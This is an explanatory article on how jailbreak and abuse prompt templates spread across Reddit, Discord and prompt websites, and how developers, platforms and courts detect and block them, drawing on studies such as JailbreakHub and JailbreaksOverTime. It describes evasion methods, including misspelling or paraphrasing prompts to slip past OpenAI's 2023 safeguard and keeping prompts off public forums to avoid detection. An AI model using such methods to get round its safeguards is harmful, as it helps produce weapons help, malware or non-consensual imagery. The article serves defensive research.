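# Harmful AI prompt templates that spread online: how they are tracked and stopped

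## What a shared prompt template is and who can act on it

A prompt template is a reusable instruction for an AI system, usually a fixed text with a slot that each user fills with their own question or photo. People post templates on forums, chat servers and social media for others to copy, and most are harmless. But some get an AI system to give out information its developer tried to withhold, such as help with weapons. Others produce sexual images of people without their consent. Harmful templates have circulated since 2022, and AI developers, the platforms that host the text, and governments have tried to stop them.

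*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a function with one or more variables. Replacing the variables with text or another medium produces a finished prompt. "Write a poem about trees" is a prompt, while "Write a poem about the following topic", followed by a blank, is a template. An image template might ask the system to redraw the person in the attached photo as a watercolor portrait. Everyone who copies it uses the same words and changes only the photo.

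Software companies use templates too. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analyzes 2,163 of them extracted from open-source programs, including tools from Uber and Microsoft. One tells the model to act as a music recommender and leaves a slot for what the listener wants, such as light music for bedtime. In an app like that, the user typically fills in the slot and never sees the rest. When a template is posted on a forum, anyone can read and edit all of it, and people soon produce variants, which are reworded, translated or shortened copies that have the same effect. Variants make a template harder to remove because a search for the original wording misses them.

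### Exploit and payload

A safeguard is anything that stops an AI system from producing harmful output, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the system that gets past its safeguards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak prompt into two parts: the exploit, which is the text that defeats the safeguard, and the payload, which is the harmful question or instruction. In a jailbreak template, the exploit is the fixed text and the payload goes in a slot. On one website that collected such templates in 2023, the slot could be a bracketed placeholder, which the visitor only had to replace with a request.

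The exploit is the part worth sharing. Anyone can write a payload, since it is only a request. Finding an exploit takes some skill or a good deal of trial and error, but once someone has posted one, readers can attach any request to it without doing that work. A jailbreak written around a single payload can't be reused this way, and Piet and colleagues argue that the extra effort it takes makes it less common. They believe, without having counted, that most jailbreaks in circulation are general-purpose. Some of their data came from a site that collected only general-purpose ones, but their reasoning about effort seems sound either way. According to their account, users promote candidates on social platforms and the ones that work become widely used, as some ChatGPT jailbreak prompts did on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites in 2022 and 2023.

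The split between exploit and payload also matters to defenders, because a developer who blocks the exploit disables it for every payload, at least until someone finds a variant that works. If the developer blocks only one payload, the exploit still works with others.

A universal jailbreak is one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, but definitions differ on how wide. Piet and colleagues define it as one that works with any payload. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, require only that it consistently get past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one domain, which in their tests was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts universal jailbreaks with narrow ones, which unlock a single specific behavior, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So a statement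 that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for a model means little unless readers know which requests the testers tried.

Getting past a safeguard can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. The drop in accuracy is also a reason to be careful with forum posts announcing that a template "works", since the poster may mean only that the model did not refuse.

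### Three kinds of harmful template

Jailbreak templates, which defeat a safeguard, are the best-known kind of harmful template. But a template can do harm without any exploit in it.

Some templates contain a harmful request that the system does not refuse. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European NGO AI Forensics, users "did not need to circumvent the system" to make Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, undress women in photos. Such a template consists only of the harmful request and a slot for the victim's picture. It contains no trick for the developer to detect, so the remedy is to add a missing safeguard or strengthen a weak one.

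Other templates are harmless as first written, and the harm comes when someone alters them or misuses what they produce, as happened with several joke prompts in 2025 and 2026. A developer may learn very little from the wording of these templates. Potapov, in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, gives the example of text for sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The message may contain nothing explicit and set off no filter, because the harm lies in sending it to someone on another service. The output of one AI system can also be the prompt for another. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russia-based actor in a covert influence operation who used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for a different video model.

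A template can change from one of these kinds to another. If a developer starts refusing a request that its system used to grant, the old wording stops working, and a variant that gets the same result is now a jailbreak.

### The safeguards a template meets

Developers train their models to decline some requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists malicious code, fraudulent content and help with harmful illegal activities among the things Claude learns to refuse. Refusal training is slow to change because it is part of the model itself, and retraining a leading model is expensive. Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

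A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Because it is separate from the main model, the developer can retrain it much more often. In June 2026 Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build one that blocked a newly reported technique.

Classifiers can miss harmful prompts (false negatives) or flag harmless ones (false positives). A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches nothing dangerous. The drawback is that the model also refuses reasonable requests from ordinary users.

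Much of the engineering aims to ease that trade-off and reduce the computation that screening requires. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, and each processed its text alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that processes the output together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognize. They then split the work into two stages. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. The first check can flag exchanges on weaker evidence because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while answering, so it adds almost no computation.

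That system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The result is strong, but it comes from the developer's own staff and covers only weapons questions. A classifier trained on those questions does nothing against a template for undressing someone in a photo.

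An AI company can ban the account of someone who uses a harmful template. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on prompts, answers and uploads. A violation usually leads to a warning or a blocked response, and only in a very limited set of cases to a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they don't show how many people were using a shared template. After a ban, the template still works for the next person who copies it, and the banned user may open a new account. By the reasoning in the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*,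 opening a new account is harder for paying users, because the company holds their billing details, which are harder to replace than an email address.

### Who can act, and on what

The developer can act most directly, by retraining the model, updating a classifier, banning accounts or limiting a feature. Anthropic, for instance, built a way to switch off Claude's computer-use tool on accounts that show signs of misuse, and X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers in January 2026. A developer normally cannot take down a post on somebody else's forum, but it can act on templates that it hosts itself. OpenAI, for example, lets users build and distribute GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that carry the builder's own instructions, and it can stop a harmful one from being distributed.

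All of this applies only when the model runs on the developer's machines. Some developers publish their models for download. They can release a safer version, but they cannot patch the copies people already have, which keep working. Skeadas (2026), in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*, points out that users can run such a model on their own hardware and train it further specifically for abuse. Potapov adds that some people sell these altered models, which the original developer cannot control. That leaves the websites that distribute the files, and the law. The United Kingdom has created an offence covering AI models optimized to make child sexual abuse images, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

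The hosting platform is the site or app where the template's text appears. It can remove the post or close the community where people trade such posts. AI Forensics describes this moderation as reactive because the platform acts on existing content after someone flags it, whereas a chatbot's developer must also act before and during the output. A takedown makes a template harder to find, but it doesn't change the AI system, and anyone who saved the text can still use it. A company that controls both the platform and the AI system, as with X and Grok, can both remove the template and change how the system responds to it.

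Courts and governments can order either party to act. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports a March 2026 ruling against X and xAI. The court held that both must prevent unlawful output even though third parties write the prompts, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Governments can also cut off a whole service. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026, and a US export-control order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

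Most of the new laws regulate the images or the AI system, not the template's text. In the United States, the FTC (2026) has enforced the TAKE IT DOWN Act since May 19, 2026. The Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image shared without consent, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. A new image made with the same template is not an identical copy, so the victim would presumably have to submit another request.

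Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that an amendment to the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban also covers systems for which such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", if the provider has not put adequate safety measures in place. Templates that a system does not refuse fit that wording fairly well, because a provider will have trouble arguing that the output is not reproducible if strangers can copy a text from a public post and get the same kind of image each time.

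British law comes closest to covering the text of a template itself. The UK already had an offence covering "paedophile manuals", and the new act extends it to material instructing people how to use AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. A shared template for making such images could plausibly count as such material. The extension does not cover templates for other purposes, such as creating malware or digitally undressing an adult.

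### Why nobody sees the whole path

People post a template in one place and use it in another, and the results often turn up in a third. Moderators of the forum where it was posted can read the text but cannot tell how many people have used it, or on whom. The AI developer can see matching prompts arrive but usually doesn't know where users found them or where the output will go. A social network that receives the finished image has no record of the prompt behind it. Potapov warns AI companies that their product "may be one step in a workflow you cannot see", and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the threat activity the company investigates is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Companies can learn some of what they are missing by sharing information. The Tech Coalition, the industry alliance where Potapov works, runs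 a program called Lantern through which members warn each other about people who exploit children online, and it has supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions. But Lantern focuses on offenders, and thousands of people can use the same template without knowing one another.

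## ChatGPT jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, 2022–2023

People post many templates in public, so outsiders can follow at least the first part of a template's path. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for ChatGPT's first year. Its title is the full name of DAN, the original ChatGPT jailbreak. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreak prompts. They recorded where and when each one appeared and tested a sample on six models. Their dataset and testing framework are called JailbreakHub. The tested models are now obsolete, so the success rates describe only 2023.

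### How the researchers found the prompts

The researchers used 14 sources on four kinds of platform. For Reddit, they ranked subreddits by the number of posts containing the word "ChatGPT" and chose three: the general r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius for sharing prompts, and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which Reddit later banned. Discord servers admit people through invitation links, so the researchers searched Disboard, a directory of servers, for the same keyword. They checked the 20 servers with the most members and kept six that had channels for collecting prompts. They also used three prompt websites and two datasets that others had already compiled.

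| Kind of platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 subreddits | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 datasets | 216 | 2 |

The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak. They looked for Reddit and Discord posts that users had tagged with words such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and treated every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a candidate. They used the "jailbreak" tag on FlowGPT, and searched for the word in the title, description or text of prompts on AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library. They counted every prompt on JailbreakChat as a jailbreak. Scripts then extracted the prompts from posts that followed a community's standard layout, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

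Jailbreak prompts make up 9.3% of the collection, but that percentage depends on the choice of sources and isn't an estimate of how common they were online. The researchers took only posts with a jailbreak tag from r/ChatGPT, so all 176 prompts from there are jailbreaks, compared with only 25 of the 3,930 prompts from AIPRM. The keyword search would also have missed communities devoted to other chatbots.

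To check the users' tags, three people independently labeled 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the ordinary ones. They agreed with one another almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers don't report how often the three labelers rejected a user's tag.

Piet and colleagues found the tags much less reliable when they relabeled JailbreakHub to train detectors. They started with 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks, a different set from the 1,405 in the JailbreakHub paper. Removing duplicates left 2,674 entries, of which only 938 met their definition of a universal jailbreak. They rejected 1,036 entries from FlowGPT alone, most of them long role-play scenarios written to get explicit content for one story. Other rejected entries were harmful requests with no exploit, harmless or borderline prompts, or notes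 telling users how to apply a prompt. Many of the rejected entries may still have broken OpenAI's rules, but they had no slot for an arbitrary request. By this strict definition, perhaps a third of what users called jailbreaks were reusable templates.

### How they grouped similar prompts

To find families of near-copies among the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, Shen and colleagues worked in four steps:

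1. They compared every prompt with every other by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one. They expressed the result as a similarity score.
2. They linked two prompts if the score was above 0.5. That kept 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500 out of nearly a million pairs.
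3. They ran the Louvain algorithm on the resulting network. It starts with each prompt in a group of its own, then moves prompts and merges groups for as long as this raises a score called modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random.
4. They read the prompts in the largest groups and gave each group a name.

This produced 131 groups. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the number doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm, though a different similarity threshold could have changed it.

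*Do Anything Now* calls its 131 clusters of similar texts "communities", the usual term in network analysis, but the word has caused confusion. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites the paper for "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which most readers would take to mean forums or groups of users. *Do Anything Now* covers only nine subreddits and Discord servers, so it could hardly have found 131 communities of people in them.

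Levenshtein distance compares characters, so a translated or thoroughly rewritten copy of a prompt looks like an unrelated text and probably ends up in another cluster. The clusters therefore capture light edits well but undercount translations and heavy rewrites.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because people share and adapt prompts that work, while the rest disappear. Their tests only weakly support this. A sample of 129 prompts from the small clusters succeeded in 64.4% of attempts on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, compared with 68.5% for prompts from the large clusters. Part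 of the difference in spread is also automatic, since a cluster with more prompts has more chances to include another account, site or later date.

Small clusters make these forums harder to monitor. Sixteen of the 129 prompts worked more than 95% of the time, and someone who tracked only the popular prompts would have missed them.

### Who posted them

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared a prompt of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. The comments under the posts are consistent with this, since much of the discussion is about whether the prompt works. But the data don't show whether the people who posted jailbreaks wrote them or copied them from another forum.

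Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. They made up 3.5% of the accounts and posted roughly 18% of the prompts. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 jailbreak prompts on three servers over 250 days in 2023, joined discussions of strategy, and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

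*It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a similar concentration in a 4chan community that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Among users who posted under a name, the ten most frequent posters wrote 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most engagement. If jailbreak forums generally work this way, banning a few dozen accounts might slow the refinement of prompts, but it would do little to stop copying, which almost anyone can do.

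### From Reddit and Discord to the websites

The large clusters usually began on Reddit or Discord and spread from there. The earliest, the DAN cluster, began with a prompt posted on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on January 8, 2023. Variants appeared on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. The researchers saw no new variants after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had kept patching its models.

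Prompt clusters tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. A developer that monitored only the prompt websites would have learned of a typical template about three weeks after forum members did. The true delay may have been longer, because the data cover only 14 sources and a prompt could have circulated earlier on X, on 4chan or in a private chat.

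One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread far more slowly. It appeared on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, people explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues write that the slow spread "may be intentional". Their caution is justified, since they have only one case and can't know how fast the prompts would have spread otherwise. Still, people who mostly didn't know each other seem to have kept to a request for secrecy for more than three months. The cluster's last recorded post came only two or three weeks after the prompts reached Reddit.

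Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to users who had begun to package a jailbreak prompt with a model and release the combination on a website as a kind of service, using Reddit and Discord more to advertise it.

Jailbreak sharing probably did shift toward prompt websites, but the data exaggerate the change. The dataset's entries from JailbreakChat end in May 2023 and those from AIPRM in June, so from September onward the website data come only from FlowGPT. Piet and colleagues discarded more than a thousand FlowGPT entries as single-purpose role-play. Two of the largest clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, both after May 2023. Some of the apparent shift may come from FlowGPT users attaching the word "jailbreak" to erotic stories.

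### JailbreakChat and FlowGPT

Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, started JailbreakChat in early 2023. According to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit prompts, try existing ones, and vote on how well they worked.

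The site was small, with 79 prompts in JailbreakHub, but it ranked them by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), so a newcomer could start at the top instead of reading through forum threads full of failures. Users could also change their votes, so a prompt could fall in the ranking when it stopped working. Piet and colleagues recovered the voting history from 188 archived copies of the site and used it to simulate which prompts people would have picked on each day of 2023. In the simulation, prompts become popular, dominate for a while and are then replaced by others. The simulation assumes that votes track use, which nobody outside the AI companies could check.

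The list was public, and OpenAI knew about Albert. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty program or a network of testers to find weak spots. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do, though it may suspend or ban users who keep violating its policies. A podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, presented Albert's work as a public service.

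Shen and colleagues write that the site stopped updating after May 2023, but Piet and colleagues say its owner maintained it into 2024.

FlowGPT was a much bigger and more general site. It contributed 8,754 prompts to JailbreakHub, including 405 tagged as jailbreaks, which came from 254 accounts. The site asked uploaders which model each prompt was for, and they named GPT-3.5 for about 90% of the jailbreak prompts and GPT-4 for under 3%. FlowGPT's security team began an investigation after the researchers reported the problem.

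SiliconANGLE (2024) covered FlowGPT's $10 million funding round and, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company was struggling to moderate the apps on its platform. By then people were using the site to share ready-made chatbots as well as text. Niu (2026) analyzed 376 not-safe-for-work chatbots on FlowGPT and sorted them into four types, including "do-anything-now bots". People can use such a bot without copying a template or even seeing one. A takedown then has to remove the bot itself, which won't turn up in a search of public posts for the wording of a known jailbreak.

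### What OpenAI changed in November 2023

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and several other developers. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report. They learned about OpenAI's response only by testing its models from outside.

The researchers took five prompts from each of 11 large clusters, 55 in all, and combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-4 wrote the questions, 30 for each of 13 topics ranging from malware to legal advice. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the response answered the question. The language model ChatGLM judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels in about 90% of 400 samples.

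The prompts had an average attack success rate of 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, mainly because it seldom refused to give financial advice or help with political lobbying, so the average overstates the prompts' effect. On questions the model normally refused, the prompts raised the success rate sharply, from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud and from 8.7% to 64.0% for malware.

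The researchers repeated the test on two later versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, to see whether the company was reacting. They then added random typing errors to 1%, 5% or 10% of the words in the prompts and tested them again on the last version.

| GPT-3.5 version and wording | Average success rate | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, original wording | 0.685 | 0.998 |
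| June 13, original wording | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| November 6, original wording | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| November 6, 1% of words altered | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| November 6, 5% of words altered | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| November 6, 10% of words altered | 0.279 | 0.857 |

The June update had little effect on these prompts, although some had been public for months. The November update stopped most of them. Afterwards, 39 of the 55 (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. The November model still answered about 42% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt, but only about 10% when one of the old prompts was attached.

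The model also refused when the researchers attached the question 1 + 1 to jailbreak prompts that had stopped working, so it was reacting to the prompts rather than the questions attached to them. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, but they could not tell whether it was a separate filter or a change in the model's training. Blocking a jailbreak prompt regardless of the question also blocks its harmless uses. Albert told Metz that he used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway, and Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament.

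A developer can't rely on blocking exact text, because one wrong letter makes a prompt different from the stored copy. A list of forbidden prompts would have missed nearly every altered version. OpenAI's safeguard evidently did more than match exact wording, since changing 1% of the words raised the average only to 0.269, when it should have gone most of the way back to June's 0.671 if the safeguard were just a list. Still, random errors that took no skill to make removed a good deal of the safeguard's effect. Automatic paraphrasing did similar damage, with the most effective prompt reaching between 0.600 and 0.714. On average, it took fewer than ten tries to produce an altered copy that did better than the original.

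The most quoted figures are for the most effective prompt in each round, so they show what a persistent user might find but are a poor guide to how a typical copy performs. The average rises until 5% of the words have errors and then falls, presumably because too many errors start to spoil the prompt.

The update also failed to block some less popular prompts. Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. Riedl had told Metz in April 2023 that "some of these jailbreaks will cease working, and new ones will be found".

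### Three filters from outside the model

A company that builds on someone else's model can't retrain it, but it can filter the questions and answers. Shen and colleagues tested three such filters on the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks the model's answer against 11 categories, such as violence and hate. Together's OpenChatKit moderation model checks both the question and the answer. Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails uses a second model to check the question before the first one answers.

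None of the three filters helped much. OpenAI's lowered the average success rate of 0.685 by 0.091, Together's by 0.030 and Nvidia's by 0.019. The researchers attribute this to training data that covered only some kinds of harm. The detailed results for OpenAI's filter fit that explanation. It reduced success by 0.192 on questions about physical harm and by 0.148 on hate speech, but by only 0.049 on malware and fraud, where a harmful answer can be politely worded.

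OpenAI's filter did much better against the most effective prompt, cutting its success rate from 0.994 to 0.563, but the prompt still worked more than half the time.

### Measurements since 2023

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this measurement. The researchers promised to update JailbreakHub twice a year, but the software index Ecosyste.ms stored a copy of its description in April 2026 that still gives December 2023 as the end of the data. *Blind Compliance* (2026) notes that jailbreaks circulate widely among enthusiasts but few people outside those communities study them.

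For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025 and ended up with 198 distinct prompts. Of these, 43% came from Discord and 31% from Reddit. The researchers tested the prompts on nine commercial models, in their original wording and in dozens of altered forms. About 2% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

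That is far below the 68.5% of early 2023, and newer models are very likely harder to jailbreak with text from a forum. But the two figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts, the alterations and the standard for success all differ. *PrompTrend* also describes a system that narrows 2.1 million posts a day to 2,800 unique "vulnerabilities", which is hard to reconcile with 198 prompts in five months. It gives a hypothetical example of how prompts move but no measured lags. Gasmi and colleagues didn't monitor prompt websites such as FlowGPT, so their data can't show whether the shift of late 2023 lasted.

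For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations between people and chatbots and analyzed a sample of about 104,000. By most of their measures, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats and did not become more complex over time. The researchers see this as evidence against an escalating arms race. Shen and colleagues had found that jailbreak prompts grew longer from month to month in 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

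The two findings may not conflict, because Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak by its tone. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic. This measure could include an exchange of insults and would miss a polite request for malware. Chat logs also show only how people use templates, not how they got them.

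## How developers look for new templates in their own traffic and online

A developer can look for new templates in the prompts that reach its own systems, or on the forums and markets where people share templates. Its traffic includes every use of a template on its service, but a new jailbreak is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary prompts. A forum post is easier to recognize, but people share many templates in places that outsiders can't read.

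### How a fixed detector falls behind

AI companies rarely release their logs, so Piet and colleagues built a dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, to stand in for a chatbot's traffic from February to December 2023. It contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. About 900 of the jailbreaks remained after they relabeled JailbreakHub. The other 3,000 come from their simulation, which used JailbreakChat's votes to draw ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick the prompts with the most net votes, and half imitated experienced users, who favor the prompts gaining votes fastest. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly every jailbreak got a different payload, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing the harmful questions.

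The researchers trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data and did not update it afterward. At a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The drop can be far steeper when a jailbreak looks nothing like the training data. In tests reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used classifier, blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. It blocked only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers applied three jailbreak methods it hadn't seen in training.

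### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Having people label every prompt that reaches a popular chatbot, so that the detector can be retrained each week, would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training. They used human labels only for the first month. After that, the detector labeled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct.

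Self-training worked as well as human labeling. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole test. The self-trained detector missed 0.3%, the same as a detector that the researchers retrained every week on the correct labels.

The method works because jailbreak templates changed slowly in 2023. If someone rewrites the opening of a popular template, last week's detector still labels the variant a jailbreak because it recognizes the rest. The next detector learns the new opening from that variant, so it can recognize a later one that keeps the opening and changes something else. But if someone posts a template that resembles nothing before it, the detector will probably label it harmless, and the next detector will learn the same mistake from that label.

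Self-training can also go wrong without any sudden change. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while a detector they never retrained caught 98.0%. Retraining less often lowered the share caught to 96.7% with monthly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months. The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. Even when they started with a full month of human labels, this cut the share caught from 99.8% to 97.8%.

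The dataset probably makes self-training look more effective than it is. Its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 different exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average, and the detector often receives text it has already been trained on. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, but the people who spent months refining prompts on Reddit and Discord would surely have tried.

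### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks with unfamiliar wording by testing what a prompt does to a model. Their method, active monitoring, begins after the model has answered. If a moderation tool rates the answer as harmful, a language model separates the prompt's exploit from its payload, which it does correctly 95% of the time. The system then attaches the exploit to ten harmful questions that a test model refuses to answer without it, and checks whether the test model now complies.

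Each of the ten questions concerns a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The system counts the kinds of harm in the answers instead of the number of harmful answers, and it requires at least five kinds to identify a universal jailbreak. A long violent story often leads a model to continue the story whatever question follows it, but ten such continuations contain only one kind of harm, so the system doesn't mistake the story for a universal jailbreak.

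Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but some of those had failed against the model.

Active monitoring was much better than self-training at catching new kinds of attack. The researchers tested both on prompts from two programs that generate jailbreak text automatically. These prompts were unlike any in the dataset. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

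However, active monitoring starts only after the user has received the answer. The method also depends on the moderation tool to flag the answer as harmful. Piet and colleagues used OpenAI's tool, which Shen and colleagues had found much less effective on malware and fraud than on physical harm. And active monitoring isn't designed for templates that contain a harmful request but no exploit, because there is no exploit to attach to the ten questions.

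### What the error rates mean in a million prompts

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks in real traffic. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are working jailbreaks and 999,000 are harmless. The error rates that Piet and colleagues measured would give roughly these results:

| Method | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
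|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 958 | 42 | 999 | 49% |
| Weekly retraining | 997 | 3 | 999 | 50% |
| Active monitoring | 959 | 41 | 9,990 | 9% |

A developer that used active monitoring to block prompts automatically would refuse 9,990 harmless prompts to stop 959 jailbreaks. It also couldn't safely train a detector on the prompts flagged as jailbreaks, because about ten in eleven of them would be harmless.

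Human analysts can use such a list because they can dismiss a false alarm without any user noticing. They also don't need to see every use of a template. One confirmed example is enough to start work on a fix, and a popular template that they miss once will probably turn up again. Still, checking almost 11,000 alarms at a minute each would take one person more than four working weeks, so analysts would need software that groups the alarms by exploit.

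The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare jailbreaks are. If only 100 of the million prompts were jailbreaks, even weekly retraining would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. The share is much lower in JailbreaksOverTime because about one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak. A false positive rate of 0.1% in that dataset also amounts to only about 20 harmless prompts, which is weak evidence of how a system would perform when screening millions.

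### From one example to a thousand

When an analyst confirms a new jailbreak, the developer may have only a handful of examples, too few to train a classifier well. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to work from a single example. They noted that attackers had publicly broken many defenses within hours of release, and argued that developers should try to spot and block new jailbreaks quickly instead of seeking a safeguard that never fails.

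Their technique, jailbreak proliferation, uses a language model to summarize the example's strategy and then write a similar jailbreak for a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 such jailbreak attempts for each strategy, added harmless prompts, and trained a classifier on the mixture.

They tested the technique with six published jailbreak methods and three language models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier learned from one example of each method, the attack success rate fell by 99.6%. To simulate attackers who adapt, they also tried altered versions of each method that the classifier hadn't seen, and the success rate for those fell by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

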